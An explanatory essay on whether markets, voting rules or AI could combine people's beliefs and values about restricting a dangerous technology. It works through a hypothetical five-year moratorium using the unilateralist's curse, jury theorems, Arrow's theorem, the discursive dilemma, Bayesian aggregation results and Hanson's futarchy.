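# Can markets or AI combine human judgements on restricting dangerous technologies?

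## What has to be combined, and why one person's judgement is not enough

Governments, scientific bodies and companies sometimes have to decide whether to restrict a technology that may do catastrophic harm. A restriction can be an outright ban, a moratorium (a ban for a fixed period), a licence requirement, or a limit on how people develop or use the technology. The people involved rarely agree on how large the risk is or what would make it worth taking.

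Aggregation uses a stated rule to turn many people's judgements or preferences into one collective answer. Voting is the familiar method, and economists and computer scientists have proposed newer ones. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers can read the price as the event's probability. Advanced AI systems might collect people's views and draft proposals for them to judge, or they might predict people's answers and respond on their behalf. How far any of these methods could settle a dispute over a dangerous technology depends on what the dispute is about.

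### A proposed five-year moratorium

Suppose ten laboratories are close to building a technology that would bring large medical and economic benefits but might kill a great many people through accident or misuse. A legislature is considering whether to ban the technology for five years, license it (a laboratory may go ahead once a regulator approves its safeguards), or allow it with no new rules.

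Any collective answer draws on beliefs, preferences and standing. A belief is the probability a person assigns to a factual claim, such as that the technology will cause a catastrophe. A preference is how a person ranks or values the outcomes, given the facts. A person has standing if their interests or views count.

We cannot tell from votes alone which of these divides people. Suppose two legislators, Ana and Ben, both think that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the benefits would be good. On a simple expected-value calculation, each should prefer allowing the technology to banning it only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Ana puts the chance at 0.1% and votes to allow. Ben puts it at 5% and votes to ban, though he might accept a licence that brought the chance below 1%. Better evidence could lead them to agree. Their colleague Carla shares Ben's estimate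 of 5% but thinks a catastrophe would be only 10 times as bad as the benefits would be good, perhaps because she gives great weight to patients the technology could cure. Her break-even point is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so she votes to allow. Ana and Carla cast the same vote for different reasons, so a study that convinced everyone of the 5% figure would change Ana's vote but not Carla's.

Somebody also has to decide whose numbers to include in the sum. The result might differ for the ten laboratories, the country's citizens and the foreigners whom an accident would reach, and counting people not yet born could change it again. Combining preferences is hard even when everyone agrees on who should vote, because economists have proved that no voting rule can meet all of certain conditions that seem modest.

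### When each developer decides alone

If the legislature does nothing, each laboratory decides for itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed why this goes wrong even if every laboratory wants only what is good for everyone.

Suppose the technology is harmful on balance, and each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as more join. In general, if n laboratories each make the mistake independently with probability p, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

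The mechanism is the same as in the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and overpay. The average laboratory may judge the project quite accurately, but the most optimistic one determines what happens. Bostrom and colleagues model this by giving a project a true value, which each actor estimates with a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about half. They give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

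Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite error. Suppose the technology is beneficial but needs the consent of all ten states that host a laboratory, and each state has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one state blocks it is then 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and note that such cases are formally the same problem, with blocking in place of acting. So a moratorium leans towards recklessness if any one laboratory can break it, and towards excessive caution if any one state can prolong it.

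Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that an actor in this position should become less likely to act, or to block, on its own judgement, until the group no longer errs systematically in either direction. Sharing data and arguments may be enough. If it isn't, a sufficiently rational actor can correct for the curse privately by estimating the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it too dangerous. In their model, each of two actors should proceed only if its own estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people wrongly take the curse to afflict all agents, including rational ones who already allow for it.

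Few real decision-makers could do that calculation, which requires knowing how many others face the same choice and how their errors are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also propose that each decision-maker follow the group in action while keeping their own opinion, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The laboratories could hold a majority vote and abide by it. With ten laboratories and independent 10% errors, the chance that six or more wrongly judge the project safe is about 1 in 7,000, compared with a 65% chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead when each acts alone. American microbiologists similarly agreed by consensus in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists splice together from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming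 the work. National law can play the same role within one country, but countries then face the same problem as the laboratories, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it.

A vote requires deciding who has standing to take part. If two of three capable laboratories favour going ahead while almost all of the millions of people the technology will affect oppose it, a vote among the three looks hard to defend. Such a vote also leaves out laboratories that never built up the capability because they thought the project a bad idea, which biases the result towards enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that the others might fairly exclude a state that wants a vote on a geoengineering project but intends to proceed whatever the result, though they leave the matter open.

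The main objection to this approach is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following their principle in the past would have done good on balance, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues from that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Their answer is speculative, since nobody has counted the failures. Still, past successes by people who acted alone are a poor guide to the moratorium,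 because they come from a world that survived its mistakes, and the harm at issue might be irreversible.

### When a majority gets it right

The 1-in-7,000 figure depends on independent errors, and so does the best-known argument for trusting majorities, the jury theorem published by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that probability is above one half, and one voter being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. The probability that the majority is correct then increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

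The effect is strong even when the individual voters are mediocre. Suppose 101 people vote on whether the technology would cause a catastrophe if allowed, and each is right 60% of the time. On average, about 61 vote correctly, and this number typically varies by about five. The majority is wrong only if the number falls to 50 or below, which is roughly two typical deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and the legislature would do better to follow one of the 101 chosen at random.

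Real voters rarely satisfy the independence assumption, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". A secret ballot does not make them independent. People who never influence one another may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, so whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Before Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons (Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019). Polling more physicists who shared this assumption would have increased confidence in the estimate without correcting it.

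Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more cautious theorem to allow for this. They assume that voters' errors are independent only given the evidence and circumstances the voters share, and that those circumstances point towards the truth more often than they mislead to the same degree. Larger groups still outperform smaller ones, but they remain fallible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the published safety studies of the technology are misleading, in which case each of the 101 voters is right 40% of the time rather than 60%. The majority is then right about 88% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise this above 90%. The chance that the studies are misleading is hard to estimate for a technology with no record of accidents.

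Enlarging the electorate can also make its decisions worse if the new members know much less than the old ones. Leaving the moratorium to a small panel of experts might avoid this problem, but on the philosopher David Estlund's view, those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the panel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt.

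All versions of the theorem require a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The question of whether the technology would kill a million people within five years has such an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Whether to ban the technology also depends on values, and philosophers disagree about whether there are facts about values for a vote to track. The theorem does not require timeless moral truths, since a standard that a society has already built for itself would be enough. But Ben and Carla share no such standard for weighing cures against deaths. A poll of 101 people would show how many hold each weighting, but the theorem gives no reason to think the more common one is correct.

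### A vulnerable world, and doubts about governing it

People disagree about how much depends on getting such decisions right. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

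Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilization at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

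One of Bostrom's imagined cases closely resembles the moratorium. Suppose that in the 1940s careful calculation had given a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that finding out whether it would had required ten more years. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany would not wait, so they might have gone ahead. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which actors with a common aim disagree about the facts. Everyone could accept the 1% and the race would still go on, so pooling beliefs would not be enough without a way to hold all the parties to the result.

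Bostrom doubts that restriction alone could protect a vulnerable world. He considers halting all technological progress unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. He finds selective restraint more promising, because delaying a dangerous technology can give protective ones time to arrive first, but this does not help where attack remains easier than defence. He thinks a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time, at a cost of about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench despots and that a captured world government might never allow a correction, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth it.

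Robin Hanson, an economist who proposed using betting markets to help choose policies, replied to a prepublication version of Bostrom's paper. His *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) argues that Bostrom looks for new reasons to want more governance but says almost nothing about its downsides, when a longer view should turn up new examples of both. Hanson had also seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the unilateralist's curse paper and had looked for such a trend but found no strong one. Hanson fears that "bad cases make bad law", and that nobody can sensibly weigh an unlikely disaster from too little governance against an unlikely disaster from too much. He would rather improve the quality of governance, so that societies can gain more of its benefits with less harm.

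Hanson's point about data counts against the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a single discovery could break a flat trend without warning. Hanson's worry about extreme cases is harder to answer, and it applies to the moratorium too. If Ben's 5% comes from an imagined scenario with no track record, an opponent can just as easily imagine a five-year ban that becomes permanent control over research, and past frequencies will not show which of them is closer to the truth.

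### Disagreement about which technologies are dangerous

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even with governance as weak as it is now. Nielsen thinks much of the argument over catastrophic risk is a disagreement about which hypothesis is true. People who believe in the friendly world will want open research, with local bans on products that prove harmful, such as leaded petrol, while those who believe in the vulnerable world may doubt whether basic research should stay open for ever. Nielsen believed in the friendly world for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously.

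People who agree on the general picture can still disagree about particular technologies. Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones assumes that people can tell them apart. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) reports that well-informed, thoughtful people often cannot agree on which is which, and that many of them find their own answers obvious.

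When Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield to protect the United States, many analysts argued that a country with less to fear from retaliation would be more likely to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might react rashly to the prospect. They and the shield's supporters disagreed mostly about how governments would behave. Some people expect brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine, to help humans keep pace with advanced AI, while others expect companies or governments to use them to influence and even dominate individuals. These two groups differ in their forecasts, and probably also in how much mental independence they would trade for greater ability.

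Bostrom warns against developing forms of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, that would let random individuals change it drastically on their own. Others regard geoengineering as part of the defence against global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has identified many risks, including a disruption of the Indian monsoon that would threaten the food supply of a considerable share of the world's population. Forecasters can partly assess that risk, but there is also the question of whose judgement should count, because the people who depend on the monsoon may have no vote in the country that releases aerosols to cool the climate.

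Nielsen wants people to regularly reassess whether each technology is dangerous or protective, rather than abandon the distinction. He wants them to draw on independent judgements from varied sources and to study more closely which past inventions turned out unexpectedly well or badly. He also wonders whether prediction markets could help judge future risks.

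## Why beliefs and values are hard to combine fairly

Better forecasts, from markets or anywhere else, would settle only part of the dispute over the moratorium. The legislature would still have to turn its members' rankings of the three options into one decision and connect those rankings to the forecasts. Economists and philosophers have proved several theorems about how this can fail. Each theorem depends on a list of conditions, so it also shows which of them a society could give up to get an answer.

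### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose the legislators fall into three groups of equal size. The cautious group ranks the options, from best to worst, as ban, license, allow. The moderate group ranks them license, allow, ban, because it wants the benefits and thinks a ban would lose them. The third group expects the largest laboratories to capture any licensing regulator, so it ranks the options allow, ban, license.

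Each of these rankings makes sense, but together they produce a cycle. The first and third groups prefer a ban to licensing, the first and second prefer licensing to allowing, and the second and third prefer allowing to a ban, so each of these votes passes by two to one. Whatever the legislature chooses, two-thirds of its members would prefer another option.

In practice, this means whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. If the legislature first votes between a ban and licensing, the ban wins but then loses to allowing the technology. If it starts with licensing against allowing, it ends with a ban, and if it starts with allowing against a ban, it ends with licensing.

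In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every social choice rule that takes people's rankings and returns a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives his conditions, which in plain terms are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any coherent rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
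- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, but more than one, no rule meets all five conditions.

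One way out is to drop unrestricted domain. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting works when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, a pattern called single-peaked preferences. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. If the three options for the technology are ordered from permissive to strict, licensing is in the middle, and the third group's preferences are not single-peaked because it ranks licensing last. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that rearranging the line does not help. Each option is some group's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle, some group will rank it last. Discussion might lead the legislators to judge the options on a single scale, but nobody can require them to, and the third group's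 worry about regulators is reasonable.

Giving up the independence condition allows rules such as the Borda count, which with three options gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose three of five legislators rank the options ban, allow, license, and the other two rank them allow, license, ban. Allowing wins by 7 points to the ban's 6, although three of the five prefer the ban. If the two then decide that licensing is the worst option and rank them allow, ban, license, the ban wins by 8 to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether banning is better than allowing. The two now also have a reason to misreport their views, since they get their favourite only by putting the ban last.

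A society could instead give up social ordering and accept a rule that returns a set of acceptable options, but the set may be large. With the three groups above, any such rule that treats all people and all options alike has to return all three options, so the legislature is no closer to a decision. Few people would accept a dictator, and the Pareto condition looks even harder to reject when people disagree only about what they want, because it just requires society to respect unanimous agreement. It is much less secure when they also disagree about the facts.

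### Majorities on the reasons and on the conclusion

Majority voting can also go wrong when a group votes on factual claims. Suppose the legislature appoints a panel of three experts, who all agree that the government should restrict the technology if it is both dangerous and impossible to contain, but not otherwise.

| | Dangerous? | Impossible to contain? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
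| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
| Third expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every expert has reasoned correctly, but the panel would report that the technology is dangerous, that nobody can contain it, and that the government should not restrict it.

The philosophers List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that it is an instance of a wider problem. Their theorem covers groups that judge at least two separate claims and a further claim that depends on them, as in the table. It shows that no rule for combining the members' judgements can meet three conditions at once. Whatever consistent and complete set of yes-or-no judgements each member holds, the rule must produce a consistent and complete set for the group. It must treat all members alike. It must also decide every claim in the same way, using only the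 members' judgements on that claim. The result is close enough to Arrow's that List and Pettit (2004) wrote a second paper comparing it with theorems about preferences.

The panel could stop deciding every claim in the same way. If it votes only on the two premises and derives the conclusion, it will recommend restricting the technology even though two of its three members oppose a restriction. The second expert also has a reason to lie under this method, because voting that the technology is not dangerous would defeat that premise and so prevent the restriction. If the panel instead votes only on the conclusion, it will recommend against a restriction but have no agreed reasons to publish, so the legislature could not tell which new evidence should change the recommendation.

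If accuracy is what matters, there is a case for voting on the premises. Suppose both premises are true, and each of 101 experts has a 60% chance of being right about each one, with all their judgements independent. By the reasoning of the jury theorem, separate majority votes on the premises will accept both about 96% of the time. But each expert accepts both only 36% of the time, so a vote on the conclusion almost always goes against restriction. A panel that votes on the conclusion can therefore be biased towards inaction even when its members are competent and unbiased.

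The panel could also take a position only when more than two-thirds of its members agree. This rule guarantees consistency in a case with two premises and one conclusion, but here the panel would take no position on anything. If the law permits whatever nobody has restricted, the laboratories could then go ahead.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, avoids the problem by limiting the range of views. Suppose an odd number of experts can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. Majority judgements are then consistent, because they match those of the expert in the middle. The three experts in the table cannot be lined up this way, because each is alone on one of the three questions and would need to be at one of the two ends. A panel of specialists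 whose views range from optimistic to pessimistic might meet the condition. A panel that combines expertise in toxicology and containment probably would not, though the legislature has good reasons to want both.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can also agree completely on what to do while disagreeing about both the facts and the values. Suppose two citizens, Anna and Ben (not the legislator in the earlier example), each assign a value of 0 to restricting the technology. Anna is almost sure the technology would transform human life, which she would hate, though she would welcome a version that was merely useful. Ben wants the transformation very much but doubts it will happen, and he thinks that without it the technology would bring accidents and expense for little gain.

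| | Chance that it transforms life | Value of allowing it if it does | Value of allowing it if it does not | Expected value of allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | −8 | +10 | −6.2 |
| Ben | 10% | +10 | −8 | −6.2 |
| Average of beliefs and of values | 50% | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Anna's expected value from allowing the technology is 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 10 = −6.2. Ben's is also −6.2, because his probabilities and values are the reverse of hers, so both want to restrict it. But a government that averages their probabilities and averages their values expects +1 from allowing the technology, so it would allow it against both their wishes. The averaged value is +1 whether or not the transformation happens, so changing the government's probability would make no difference.

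Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this is a general problem. They wanted a group to decide the way an individual should under decision theory, by settling on probabilities and values separately and then choosing the option with the highest expected value. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and the group's values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members agree on, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only ways of combining beliefs that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group takes its probabilities from one person.

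In Anna and Ben's case, the government still allows the technology if it adopts Anna's probability of 90% but averages their values. It restricts the technology only if it also gives her values more than about 57% of the weight. If it uses a probability of 50%, it allows the technology however it weights their values. So the government can act on their shared wish for a restriction only by siding with one of them on the facts and giving that person's values more weight.

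Allowing for people's uncertainty about the exact probability does not always solve the problem. When economists represent this uncertainty by giving each person a set of plausible probabilities, society can respect everyone's values only if at least one probability is plausible to all of them. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others and finds a stricter limit. If people's values are sufficiently varied and their best guesses differ even slightly, a planner who respects every unanimous preference must ignore somebody.

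Sharing the same vague beliefs does not always help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians agree that the chance of some state of the world lies between 20% and 80%. A reform would give the first politician 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and the second −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some probability in the shared range. If society must respect this shared hesitation, it cannot prefer the status quo. But the politicians' average payoff from the reform is −20 in either case, so a society that weighs them equally should reject it. Legislators considering a technology with no accident record may be in a similar position, sharing a wide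 range of estimates from which each side picks the end that suits it.

### Whether such agreement deserves respect

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, the philosopher and economist Mongin (2015) argues that agreement like Anna and Ben's has no force. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of goods and people to end the old way of life. The rest expect it to add a little convenience without threatening traditions they love. Mongin thinks an international body should not treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. He holds that a bare preference gives an outside observer no reason to act, so the observer has to look at the reasons behind it, and here those reasons contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer has to decide that on other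 grounds.

Such cases are common in the standard theory of rational choice. Mongin shows that if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, and their probabilities differ at all, they would agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

People can support the same policy for opposing reasons even when they agree on all the facts. In a second version of the story, everybody knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. One camp wants the first effect and puts up with the second, while the other camp does the opposite. A moratorium could attract a similar coalition. Some supporters might want to prevent accidents and regret the laboratories' lost profits, while others might want to hurt the laboratories and care little about accidents. More forecasting would not make them agree on their reasons.

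Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reach a similar conclusion using the example of two men who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight, but they cannot both be right about the odds. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they do not claim that society should stop it.

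Gilboa and colleagues replace the Pareto condition with a weaker one, which applies only when everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome that the options could produce. If every individual is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to one, and society's values are a weighted sum of individual values. So the averaging that overruled Anna and Ben is legitimate on this view. The theorem does not fix the weights, and even making them all positive requires further conditions. The result matters to Gilboa and colleagues partly because, if combining everyone's views were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the people who voted against it.

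*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a later test that is easier to apply by hand. Unanimity counts only if there is a single belief that would justify the choice to each person if everyone held it. Anna would restrict the technology only if the chance of a transformation was above 56%, and Ben only if it was below 44%. No probability satisfies both, so their agreement fails the test. Suppose instead that one legislator puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and would ban the technology at anything above 1%, while another puts it at 15% and would ban it at anything above 9%. They also disagree about the facts, but both would want the ban if the chance was 15%, so their agreement passes.

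The test also shows that Anna and Ben's coalition is fragile. If they talked and settled on a probability of 50%, each would expect +1 from allowing the technology, by their own values, and both would switch sides. If they both became convinced of Anna's 90%, Ben would switch. A moratorium meant to buy time for research would break up the coalition as soon as the research led them to agree on any probability. That is a good reason to give their agreement little weight. It does not show that allowing the technology is right, because 50% is only the midpoint between the estimates of two confident people, at least one of whom is badly wrong.

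Mongin's argument still allows for respecting people's decisions, which he separates from their preferences. If citizens unanimously elect a president for conflicting reasons, the election is still valid, because democratic authority rests on the decision itself. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, makes a similar distinction and calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links individual preferences to the general good. So if Anna and Ben were the whole electorate and voted for the ban, a government could have democratic grounds for carrying it out, but not for claiming that their votes show the ban is good for them.

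### Averaging beliefs has problems of its own

Averaging probabilities can lose information. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, but the same reasoning applies to safety inspections. Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if two independent safeguards are both defective, and each has a 1% chance of being defective. Two inspectors test one safeguard each. Each finds a defect and reports a 1% chance of catastrophe, because that is the chance that the other safeguard is defective too. The average is 1%, but catastrophe is certain. The legislature could have worked this out from the two reports, because an inspector whose safeguard was sound would have reported zero. If the inspectors had read each other's reports before the averaging, both would have revised their estimates to 100%, and averaging would have done no harm.

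This counts against the condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler defend. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the condition can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. It also argues that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their information.

The choice of average also affects the result. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. The ordinary average is 25.5%. A geometric average, which multiplies the two experts' odds and takes the square root, gives about 9%. If the law banned technologies with a risk above 10%, the choice of average would decide whether this one was legal. Suppose a test then gives a result that both experts consider ten times as likely if the technology is catastrophic. The ordinary average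 gives 50% if the experts update before the legislature averages their estimates, but 77% if the legislature averages first and then updates. The geometric average gives 50% in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, under some mild further conditions, a group that wants to maximize expected value and learn from evidence in the standard way has to combine its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically.

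### Whose units to use

The tables above put Anna's and Ben's values on one scale, which hid a separate difficulty with averaging values. The classic argument for adding up people's values is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that every individual, and society too, maximizes expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome, judged by the gambles they would accept to get it. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

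Harsanyi's sum seems to escape Arrow's theorem because it takes account of how strongly people feel, while Arrow's rules use only rankings. But as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out, Harsanyi's set-up assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and they think much political disagreement comes from differences in belief. They write that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them.

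The theorem also does not determine how much weight each person's values should get, and people's choices cannot reveal it. Suppose restricting the technology counts as 0 for everyone. A patient it might cure values allowing it at +10, and someone who lives beside the laboratory values allowing it at −8. The sum is +2, so society should allow it. If we double all the neighbour's numbers, the neighbour would still make the same choices among all possible gambles, so nothing either person does could show which scale is right. But allowing the technology now counts as −16 for the neighbour and the sum is −6, so society should restrict it.

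Some economists have concluded that nobody can make such comparisons. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* recounts Lionel Robbins's argument from the 1930s that utility has no natural unit and that people may differ in how strongly they feel things. One reply is to set the units by convention, with 0 for each person's worst outcome and 1 for their best. This treats everyone's range of feeling as equal, which can give odd results. If the only choice is whether to restrict a technology, a patient who will die without it counts the same as a shareholder in a rival company who will lose a little money if it is allowed. With one such patient and two such shareholders, restriction wins by two to one.

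Most people would reject that result without hesitation, which suggests that they compare one person's gains with another's, at least roughly. A society can use such judgements to set the weights, but it then has to decide who has standing to make them, which the theorem does not settle.

### Sending facts and values to different institutions

An intuitive approach is to have experts estimate the risks and elected politicians decide which risks are worth taking. Robin Hanson's futarchy is a bolder version, in which voters define a measure of welfare and betting markets choose the policies expected to raise it. Hanson said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that democracy combines both values and information but handles information badly, so he would reform only that part.

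A scheme that strictly separates estimating probabilities from setting values meets Hylland and Zeckhauser's separation conditions by design. It can therefore overrule a unanimous public, unless it takes its probabilities from one person. If an agency reported a 50% chance of transformation to a legislature that averaged its voters' values, the legislature would allow the technology even though Anna and Ben both oppose it. Such a scheme can also overrule a majority. Suppose two of three citizens think the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and two of three think any chance above 1% is too high, but only one thinks both. Separate votes on the fact and the value would lead to a ban that two of the three oppose.

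If Mongin and Gilboa and colleagues are right, overruling Anna and Ben is less troubling, because Anna and Ben's agreement rests on a factual dispute that evidence could settle. Overruling the majority is harder to excuse, because two of the three citizens have consistent reasons for opposing the ban, and the government would have to tell them it was acting on a combination of opinions that neither of them holds.

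Tyler Cowen, an economist at Hanson's university, made a more basic objection in 2007, when he doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. The theory partly supports him. Everything above treats outcomes as final, so that Anna's −8 measures only how much she dislikes a transformed world. But her −8 presumably also includes guesses about what would follow, such as whether people would still have work. Mongin reports this as a powerful criticism of economists who reject the Pareto principle while the facts are uncertain but accept it for outcomes, because any outcome they name has uncertain consequences of its own. A legislature that treated Anna's number as a pure value would also be using her forecasts, which no expert had checked.

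Hanson replied that he had never called the separation easy. Cowen later told a newspaper that bad governance is too complex a problem to solve with predictions alone, and Hanson's *Cowen Disses Futarchy* answered that the same complaint applies equally to electing representatives. Hanson is right to compare futarchy with existing institutions, since legislatures mix beliefs and values in every vote.

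Hanson's *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* describes a rival proposal by the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, which avoids separating values from beliefs by having markets predict whether people will later approve of a decision. Abramowicz warns that separating the two creates a new opportunity for error, because the legislature may define its measure of welfare badly. Hanson acknowledges this danger, and Abramowicz accepts that the later evaluators might make systematic mistakes that traders would correct.

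The best reply to Cowen is that separating beliefs from values can be useful even when the separation is incomplete. People with opposite values can agree on the wording of some questions, such as whether the technology would kill more than a million people within five years, and a society loses little by sending those questions to whoever forecasts best. But Anna and Ben would disagree about whether the technology had transformed human life for the worse, even after seeing the result. The legislature may send forecasters only the question about deaths, because it has a clear answer, and leave Anna's objection, which is not about deaths, out of the decision.

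## Markets that recommend whether to restrict

Under futarchy, a legislature would try to account for Anna's objection by writing it into a measure of national welfare. Traders would then bet on which policy would raise that measure most, and the winning policy would become law. Hanson (2000) set out the scheme in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* and answered 33 objections to it. He aimed to show only that the idea deserves a prototype.

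### Voters choose the goal and traders choose the policy

Under futarchy, the main task of elected representatives is to define national welfare and oversee the agencies that measure it afterwards. They might start with GDP and then add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. They would also decide whose welfare counts, and how much. In one of Hanson's examples, any person anywhere gets a weight of 10%, while allies, possible children and likely immigrants get 50%.

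This vote on the measure expresses preferences, and the market supplies only beliefs. Ben, the legislator, treats a catastrophe as 100 times as bad as the benefits are good, while Carla treats it as 10 times as bad. If traders put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, a measure using Ben's figure leads to a ban, and one using Carla's lets the technology go ahead. Better trading cannot settle which measure to use. Because futarchy handles beliefs and values separately, it can also overrule a unanimous public whose members agree for opposite reasons.

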